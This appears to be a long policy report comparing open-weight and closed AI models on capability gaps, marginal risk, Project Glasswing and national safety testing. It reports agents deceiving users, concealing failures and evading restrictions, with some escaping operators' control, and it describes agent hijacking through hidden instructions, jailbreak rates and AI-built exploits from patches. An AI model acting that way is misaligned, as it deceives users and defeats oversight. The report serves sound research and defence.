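Sebastian Raschka's December 2026 comparison gives the most recent general figures. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he used one fixed version of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index because the company's better-known Intelligence Index changes too often for comparisons over several years. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, although neither score had changed, because a gap counted up to the present grows by one day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears. An average over several months is therefore usually larger than the gap on release day.

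Raschka's figures also vary by developer. The gap at release was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Attackers can use the best open-weight model available, so Ergo's longer gap gives defenders no extra time.

The gap also depends on what is being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general gap of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Lee and Barry (2026) found that the gap in hacking was also longer than Epoch's general gap, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

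Researchers can disagree about how far even a single open-weight model trails closed ones. For GLM-5.2, yaroslavvb (2026) matched dates on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, while CAISI and AISI ran their own tests.

| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests (NIST) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
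| AISI's narrow hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI's general tests (NIST) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two government institutes agree closely on narrow hacking skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trails closed models more in general ability than in hacking, while tests of Kimi K3 suggest the opposite, so open-weight models don't always lag more in dangerous fields.

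The gap is longer for anyone without powerful machines. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one listed configuration for running it has 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. A criminal using only a home computer may therefore be up to a year behind, while one who rents machines is only a few months behind.

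### A worked example of the preparation window

GPT-5.5, one of the two models behind the jump in hacking ability in spring 2026, came out on April 23. If AISI's gap of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model of similar skill would come out between August 23 and November 23.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, five days after the earliest date. Testers disagree about whether the release closed the window. CAISI's four-month estimate and the tests by Fasano and colleagues suggest it did. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months, counted back from August, puts the model where closed models were in January or February, before the jump. Defenders would be wise to plan for the shorter estimate, since they lose little by finishing early.

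A four-month lag can give a well-staffed software maker enough time to fix its security bugs. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Firefox also updates itself on most users' computers.

Suppose a company that makes hospital scanners needs six weeks to find the flaws in its software with GPT-5.5 and another six to write and test repairs. Hospitals then take three months to install the repairs because they can't easily switch the scanners off. If the company starts on the day GPT-5.5 comes out, the work ends in mid-October. If open-weight models trail by seven months, that is about five weeks before one matches GPT-5.5. If they trail by four months, the hospitals are exposed for almost two months,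 and longer if the company has to wait for access to GPT-5.5.

Publishing a security fix is risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic had Mythos Preview study 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight. It also built eight complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without having the source code. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to the study, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*, an individual could now work through a month of fixes in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars.

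Open-weight models can also turn public software fixes into attacks before the fixes reach users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to do this with Firefox fixes, producing working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

The preparation window thus helps more with old flaws than with new ones. Defenders can use the months before an open-weight release to clear their backlog of unfixed flaws, but afterwards they may have only hours to install each newly published fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Attackers already move that fast in some cases. Digital Today cites a Google report in which they exploited one newly disclosed flaw after 20 hours and another in under ten, though it doesn't establish that they used AI.

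By the end of October, the software industry as a whole had clearly not finished preparing. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws, overstretched emergency responders and a rise in discoveries that Lambert expected to take a long time to level off. Discoveries can also rise because defenders are working harder, so the rise doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

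Preparing for a biological threat takes longer. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation, and most of the world waited longer for doses. Work on a vaccine also can't begin during the preparation window if the pathogen is still unknown. Governments can require checks on orders for synthetic DNA, improve disease surveillance and stockpile protective equipment, but a new law or factory seldom takes less than a year. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, governments need to start well before the closed model comes out.

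The biological gap is also less well measured than the hacking gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology as well as hacking tasks. AISI's comparison covered only hacking. In AISI's trends report, people without scientific training who used closed frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But writing a procedure is far easier than carrying it out, so an equal score on a biology test doesn't mean a novice with the open-weight model could make a weapon.

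### What would shrink or widen the gap

Extending current trends gives contradictory answers. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that open models were 4.4 months behind. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The main problem with this projection is that small changes in either rate would move the date a long way, though Mozilla also campaigns for open models. *How far behind are open models* uses different tests and finds that the gap has been growing since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025.

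An earlier forecast, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, used the Intelligence Index to predict when open-weight models would match closed ones. It failed, since on the predicted date the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind by Raschka's measure.

Distillation, cheaper training, and published research that lets followers skip the leaders' failed experiments would each narrow the gap. Closed developers could widen it by learning from their customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on live user feedback could help closed models dominate open-weight ones in at least one technical area. Developers get much less of that feedback when users run downloaded copies on their own machines.

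Decisions about release can change the gap without any technical progress. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk found developers are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons are shifting from safety reviews to business. Whatever the reason, each month of delay gives defenders another month to prepare. If a leading open-weight developer stopped publishing weights, the gap would grow until another open-weight developer reached the same level.

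Estimates of the gap can mislead because most start counting when a closed model becomes public. If a company first uses a model internally for six months, the measured gap leaves out those months. Defenders benefit from that extra time only if the company lets them use the model or tells them what it can do.

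## Whether open release adds more risk than benefit

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm the release adds to what was already possible. Attackers may already have some of the model's abilities through older tools, earlier models or a closed model with weak safeguards. Much of the debate about open weights is over how large the marginal risk is and whether the benefits outweigh it.

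### The marginal risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to judge the added harm for one kind of misuse at a time. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm happens without open models.
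3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, compared with older technology or closed models.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The steps help explain why researchers reached opposite conclusions. One study found that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, while another pointed out that the same information was on the internet. Neither fact shows how much the models added. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against the steps and found six incomplete. Those six might still have been right about the danger, but they didn't demonstrate that open models increased it.

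The method can also reveal large risks. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a laptop, and that person has little defence.

They acknowledge that the method alone can't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits or account for the downsides of withholding the model, and it can't be used to assess dangers nobody has thought of.

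### Cyberattack and biological misuse

The table applies the six steps to hacking and biology, with newer evidence where it changes the 2024 answer.

| Step | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Making a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, criminal groups or states | A small group or a state that wants to spread a pathogen |
| Risk without open models | Automated tools have helped attackers find flaws for years | Much of the information is public, but attacks are rare |
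| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for people who report flaws | Checks on orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance |
| Evidence of added risk | None known in 2024; working attacks by researchers in 2026 | Little in 2024; stronger results on written tasks since |
| Ease of defence | The same models can help, but repairs take time | Most new defences take years |
| Main uncertainty | Whether defenders keep better tools than attackers | Whether written advice leads to success in a laboratory |

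In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a low marginal risk of hacking. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for software flaws with open models. Dark web sellers advertised tools for this, but nobody could tell whether they used open models. The low-risk judgement is now out of date because researchers have used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on browsers. Their demonstrations don't show how often criminals do the same.

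Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. AISI has since found that closed frontier models help novices write laboratory procedures, which weakens the first point but not the second.

How much risk an open release seems to add can depend on what it is compared with. Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers rarely write down. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. gpt-oss therefore added little risk compared with the models that people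 could already download, but it might add a great deal compared with an internet search in 2023.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises OpenAI's reasoning, calling the danger of existing models a moving target. Using closed models as the comparison is difficult for a different reason, because it requires estimating how often their safeguards fail. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

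### How small additions accumulate

Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 successful cyberattacks a year, and each new open-weight model raises the current number by 5%. The first release adds 50 attacks, and the tenth adds about 78 because it starts from a higher total. After ten releases there are 1,629 attacks a year, 63% more than at the start, although no developer reported an increase above 5%.

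A percentage increase in risk also doesn't show how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

*Marginal risk is BS*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each release, without hiding anything, by advancing at the same speed in smaller steps. A model that adds 10% to the risk might look unacceptable, while two successive models that add 5% each would pass.

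One remedy is to set a limit on total risk before judging individual releases, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) advises. If society had decided to tolerate no more than 1,250 attacks a year, the fifth release in the example would push the total over the limit, even though it adds the same 5% as the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that each company state whether it measures added risk against a world without modern AI or against the most dangerous models already available.

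Under a fixed limit, a developer may have to withhold a model even though a rival has already published an equally dangerous one. The developer then gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says it is unresolved whether to compare new models with a fixed baseline or with one that changes as other models are released.

The example also assumes that each model gives attackers something new and that defences never improve. Ten models with the same abilities would add much less risk than ten successively stronger ones, because an attacker needs only one. Better defences could also lower the total risk between releases. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how the method can fail rather than forecasting the actual risk.

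### What open weights make possible

Some of the clearest evidence that open release is beneficial comes from safety research outside AI companies. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal activity in full or to test whether fine-tuning removes its safeguards. The work that exposed weaknesses in tamper-resistant training depended on this access. Closed developers also retire models, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat, and their filters can block legitimate studies of harmful behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues mention research that needed a model without safety filters because it simulated how people behave online, including their toxic speech.

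*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that this research and greater public awareness of AI's capabilities can both reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It acknowledges that open weights could also help outsiders build more powerful AI, and it doesn't fully justify its position because doing so would require difficult estimates. Some research also needs more than the weights. For example, studying how a model acquired a bias requires the training data as well.

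Running a model privately, as Hugging Face did after July's break-in, keeps sensitive data in-house. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a host lose most of this benefit because the host receives their data.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run, according to MIT Sloan. Yet open models handled only about 20% of the text processed on OpenRouter. Customers may have thought closed models' better performance was worth the higher price, or found it hard to switch. Demand has since moved towards open models, which held most of the top ten places on OpenRouter in August 2026.

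There is less evidence for wider economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models themselves, so they relied on comparisons. They cite one study's forecast that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. Open-source software is an imperfect comparison, because most of it runs on an ordinary computer and the largest open-weight models do not.

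Users who run their own copy of a model depend less on a supplier. An order like the White House's restriction on Claude Mythos and Fable could not switch off a downloaded model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values open models partly because they make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Astral Codex Ten argues that only a model with open weights can truly belong to its user.

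Variety among models can also limit how far a single fault spreads. Kapoor and colleagues liken relying on one AI model to relying on a few processor designs, which turned the Meltdown and Spectre flaws into industry-wide security problems. But open weights don't guarantee variety. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products share a few open base models, one flaw can cause failures in all of them.

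Open weights also give more people control over what AI may do. People who hold a model's weights can change which answers it treats as acceptable, a decision that a closed developer makes alone, or adapt the model to a language the developer neglected. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Özcan and colleagues report that more of the contributors came from Asia, Africa and Latin America, which GitHub linked indirectly to the availability of open tools.

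Releasing model weights doesn't remove the largest concentrations of power. A few companies make most of the specialised chips, and only well-funded developers can train a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report* identified a key gap in the evidence on whether open releases reduce market concentration overall.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

On July 24, 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, 25 companies and groups published an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models (Microsoft, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). Officials had accused Moonshot of distilling an American model and had raised the possibility of sanctions. OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, and the list of signatories had grown to 235 companies by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

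Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on Anthropic's website on July 27.

| Issue | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a model | Released weights are beyond the developer's control | Agrees |
| Banning open weights | The wrong response to the risks | Agrees; a ban on use by US businesses would not stop criminals |
| Access, competition and customer control | Open weights improve all three | Mostly agrees, but limits the claim about competition to some uses |
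| Developing safeguards | Many outside researchers can find faults and improve protections | The opposite is at least as likely |
| Attack and defence | Defenders need models comparable to those attackers have | Broad access may help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Relying on closed models | They can fail unseen, and a few providers become points of failure | Does not answer directly, but wants closed models tested too |
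| Distillation | A normal technique; targeted laws should deal with abuse | Agrees on targeted laws and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| New rules | Avoid premature restrictions; tie protections to demonstrated harms | Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models |

Some evidence supports the signatories' claim about safeguards. Outsiders have used open weights to find out which safeguards fail, and developers of closed models have missed serious faults in them. But finding a fault in an open-weight model doesn't fix the copies already in use.

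Both sides want decisions based on evidence, but the signatories would wait for demonstrated harm, while Amodei would test models before release. Nobody can recall published weights, so harm discovered after release can change only later decisions. That favours testing first, at least for the most capable models. Testing small models from startups and universities would bring little benefit, and Amodei supports exempting them.

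His proposal leaves out what should happen to an open-weight model that fails the tests. If the developer may not publish it, the model is banned. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but *Astral Codex Ten* calls this position ambiguous, because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights a month after his reply. A strict test might have prevented that release and the benefits to defenders that Z.ai claimed for it.

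### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia, the chipmaker whose chief executive promoted the letter, sells the hardware people use to run downloaded models. Il Foglio's *Zuckerberg vs Amodei* (2026) reports that Nvidia has also committed $26 billion to building its own open models. Meta and Mistral publish weights, Hugging Face distributes them, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to them. All of these signatories gain when people use more open-weight models.

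Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and a cheap competitor threatens that income. The company was also preparing to go public, according to Mint's *Anthropic versus Nvidia differ on how to contain Chinese AI*. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and others accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamper Chinese rivals. Amodei denied this but acknowledged that a ban on open models would protect American AI companies from competition. He proposed tighter limits on chip sales to China, which would hurt Nvidia in a market its chief executive has valued at up to $50 billion.

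OpenAI and Google signed the letter even though both earn more from closed models than from open ones, which is some evidence that companies don't simply defend their business models. But signing required little of them, because the letter doesn't commit any company to publish weights. These commercial interests are a reason to check each side's claims against independent evidence, and the claim about defenders is the easiest to check.

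### Project Glasswing and the repair of software

Anthropic's Project Glasswing tests whether giving selected defenders a strong model early makes software safer. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. It added about 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The partners quickly found more flaws than before. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Cloudflare, like Mozilla, controls its own code and employs people to fix it.

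Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 such projects. The scan found 23,019 suspected flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as serious. Specialists checked 1,752 of those and found that about nine in ten were real, but only 62% were as serious as rated. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they didn't have time to design fixes.

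Over three weeks in the same spring, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the faster pace mainly to businesses repairing their own code, whereas its reports on open-source projects had to go through volunteers. The number of people available to repair software may therefore matter more than having the best model.

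Anthropic expected many more fixes in open-source projects, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but few appeared in its public record. The security researcher Patrick Garrity examined that record as of November 2 in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The record listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since early September, the number of findings had risen by almost 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not consider them vulnerabilities.

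The true number of repairs is probably higher. Garrity's search found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's record. That record also began with the same 23,019 flaws as the open-source scan, so it probably leaves out repairs that partners made to their own products. Even so, flaws have been found far faster than they have been fixed.

Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, according to *VulnCheck*. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, or most may never have been useful to attackers. In the spring, the security expert Bruce Schneier had already objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

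These results weaken the signatories' argument that broad access favours defenders. If repair is the bottleneck, publishing another model that finds flaws gives attackers more targets and adds to the maintainers' backlog. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that is unrepaired. Broad access would help defenders more if the model could also write fixes that maintainers trust or help them reject mistaken reports.

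But Glasswing doesn't show that restriction is enough either. About 200 organisations received early access, but most hospitals, town councils and small software firms did not. Until an open-weight model catches up, typically within months, they depend on others to find and fix flaws in the software they use. Once it does, they at least have a tool comparable to the one attackers have.

The balance of risk and benefit therefore varies within software. Browser makers gain an advantage from a few months' head start, but a volunteer project may not answer a vulnerability report, and a hospital may be slow to install a fix. Selected companies may get early access, and everyone else later access, before these slower defenders can make use of either.

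### Biology and the time defence takes

Amodei's strongest example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US government programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. A downloaded model might help scientists design a vaccine faster, but it wouldn't much shorten the time needed to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to people.

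An essay in *Astral Codex Ten* expresses less worry, although it describes bioterrorism as scarier than hacking. On Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by groups other than states, the median number of deaths is zero. The essay argues that AI would make such attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first successful attacks would be small. Governments would then respond, probably by banning open-weight models. The essay concedes that a large attack might come first if AI improves very quickly and attempts are very rare.

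Another weakness of the argument is that banning open release after the first attack wouldn't remove the model that had helped the attacker. Other controls, such as checks on DNA orders, would still work, but they take so long to introduce that governments can't wait for a warning before starting.

Developers may be able to avoid part of this trade-off. Most of the benefits of open weights, such as private record-keeping, cheaper software and support for neglected languages, don't require the model to contain information on how to alter a virus. A developer could filter that information out, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, or withhold the part of the model that contains it. Amodei cites work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on the second approach. Vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, but they could apply for vetted access to a closed model.

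Filtering works less well for hacking, so there the decision still depends on how quickly defenders can repair their software.

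## Whether developers in different countries govern their models differently

Chinese models score lower on safety than American ones in the best-known tests. Most of these tests compare Chinese models that anyone can download with American models that run behind their developers' filters. The difference could come from training, the filters, or both. To find out whether the developer's country matters, testers need to compare models from different countries that have the same release type.

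### Country and release type

| Developer's country | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia), Muse Spark Open (Meta), Ergo (Amazon) | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), Gemini 4 (Google), Wonder (Meta) |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), DeepSeek V4-Pro | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) |
| France | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) | – |

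Kimi and Nemotron come from different countries but have the same release type. GLM and DeepSeek share both country and release type, so any difference between them has to come from the companies, or from the models' age and ability. Qwen4-Max is both Chinese and closed, so comparing its safeguards with Claude's would show how well a Chinese developer protects a model when it keeps full control. But Bloomberg reported its launch only in November 2026, so the evidence so far comes from other models.

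### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two large differences in security.

The first was in agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

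The second was in jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

One of the four American models was gpt-oss, which has open weights, so CAISI could have separated the effect of country from that of release type. NIST's summary, however, gives only a single figure for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that American models' rates of complying with jailbreaks ranged from 5% to 12%. If that range includes gpt-oss, an American open-weight model resisted jailbreaks far better than DeepSeek's models did, probably because of training. Ticong adds that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service did not affect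 the results.

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win. When CAISI published the results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The government's interest is a reason to examine CAISI's methods closely, but the agency also publishes findings that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average, but when it later tested DeepSeek V4, NIST reported that the Chinese model was more cost-efficient than the American reference model on five of seven benchmarks.

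### GLM-5.2's mixed results

By July 2026, a Chinese open-weight model resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested each model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. The testers chose from 31 publicly known attacks, using whichever had worked best against that model in earlier trials. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models.

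Training an open-weight model to resist hijacking remains valuable after release because that resistance protects the person running the model. A criminal who downloads GLM-5.2 has a reason to remove its refusals, but a business that uses it to sort email has good reason to keep its resistance to hidden instructions.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. CAISI gave it 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, such as breaking into a system without permission. It refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, which don't state a malicious purpose, it never refused. In biology, it answered sensitive questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether it answered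 and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

GLM-5.2 did worse on SaferAI's test, where it refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark with it. The two tests probably gave different results because they framed their requests differently. GLM-5.2 seems to react to stated bad intentions, which a competent attacker would leave out.

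SaferAI also has a position in the debate, and its executive Henry Papadatos says the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. But its finding on hacking is consistent with CAISI's ExploitBench result and with what UK AISI and CAISI saw in Kimi K3. The simple techniques Fasano and colleagues used against GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time.

### Trained refusals and outside filters

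None of these comparisons with Claude shows which company trained its model better, because CAISI tested the models' safeguards under different conditions. It tested Claude and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with the developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as bare weights, with only the refusals trained into them. The results do show how much protection a business would have to add to a downloaded model, and roughly what a malicious user could get from each model.

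Filters can greatly reduce how often jailbreaks succeed. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) cites a test in which Anthropic added classifiers to a Claude model and cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic used different attacks from CAISI's, so the 86% can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's 94%, but the test does show that filters alone could produce a gap nearly as large as the one CAISI reported between American and Chinese models.

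CAISI could run a more informative test by giving the same malicious requests to GLM-5.2 and to the versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it used to measure ability. Those versions had their outer safeguards switched off, so the test would compare the three companies' training directly.

Testers can also include the Chinese developer's filters. CAISI warns that its results might have been different if it had used Z.ai's own service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 through Moonshot's filtered service and through another host that ran the official weights without a filter. Such a comparison can show what a Chinese developer protects when it controls access. But only the version on Moonshot's service reasoned before answering, so some of the difference could come from the reasoning and not the filter.

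### American and Chinese open-weight models compared

A study by Ubicloud, a cloud company, comes closest to holding release type fixed. Ubicloud commissioned the firm Superagent to test three open-weight models, one American and two Chinese, with the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. The tests covered refusals, jailbreaks, hidden instructions, protection of secrets and faithfulness to source documents.

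Superagent first used published benchmarks, then had an AI agent invent about 12 attacks for each model in each area and change tactics when an attack failed. An attack also counted as successful if the model refused in its answer but gave the forbidden content in its visible reasoning. Many standard tests check only the answer and would miss this.

| Model | Country | Release | Published benchmarks, out of 100 | Successful invented attacks |
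|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | Closed | 95.0 | 6 of 60 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | Open | 93.8 | 27 of 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | United States | Open | 93.6 | 31 of 63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | 78.9 | 40 of 63 |

Kimi did slightly better than Nemotron in both parts. Invented attacks succeeded 42% of the time against Kimi and 49% of the time against Nemotron, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few attempts. They succeeded 63% of the time against DeepSeek. The gap between the two Chinese models, Kimi and DeepSeek, was therefore 21 percentage points, three times the gap between Kimi and the American model, Nemotron.

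The models also had different weaknesses. Two of 12 jailbreaks worked on Nemotron, compared with five of 12 on Kimi. But Nemotron followed hidden instructions in 11 of 12 attempts, while Kimi did so in nine of 15. For a business choosing between them, these figures would be more useful than the developers' nationalities.

The three open-weight models ran with little or no outside protection, and Superagent excluded any prompt that a provider blocked before it reached the model. Claude ran with Anthropic's usual safeguards. Superagent thinks these explain most of Claude's lead, although the study didn't test that. Superagent proposes building safeguards for open-weight models, so it benefits from finding that they need some. Claude Opus 4.8, which came first, helped run the study and write it up. Neither fact gives an obvious reason to favour Kimi over Nemotron.

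The invented attacks would be different if someone repeated the study, so the exact ranking deserves little weight. Still, the result counts against the idea that an American open-weight model is safer simply because it is American. DeepSeek's poor result also matches CAISI's test of older DeepSeek models, and much of the evidence people cite about "Chinese models" is about DeepSeek.

Closed American models also differ from one another. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which each work on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

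A team led from Fudan University in Shanghai reached a similar conclusion after testing earlier models on language, images and combinations of the two (Ma, 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…*). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the most consistent safety results. This is stronger evidence of OpenAI's lead than an American test would be, because a Chinese team had no national reason to put an American model first. The tests don't support a general American lead, since Gemini and Grok had uneven results, as did Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

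The record of agents acting against instructions doesn't clearly favour China or the United States. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived users, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control, whereas agents at American companies had. But OpenAI and Anthropic published what they found in their own logs, and similar incidents could go unreported if Chinese developers don't do the same.

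### What companies publish about safety

Companies' published safety work differs more clearly than their models' test scores. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to cause harm and published the results. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and CAISI notes that Z.ai also reported no results of its own for hacking ability, hijacking or refusals. Both models are open-weight, so release type doesn't explain the difference.

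Z.ai's safety practices changed within months. Axios reported in August that the company was holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, and in November Z.ai helped write a risk framework for open-weight models. An assessment of Chinese developers based on GLM-5.2 would already be out of date for Z.ai, which made that model.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, rates companies' practices twice a year. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* says that seven researchers and governance experts based the July 2026 ratings on public information and companies' survey answers. They graded six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported the grades given below.

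| Place | Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| 2–3 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | United States | C |
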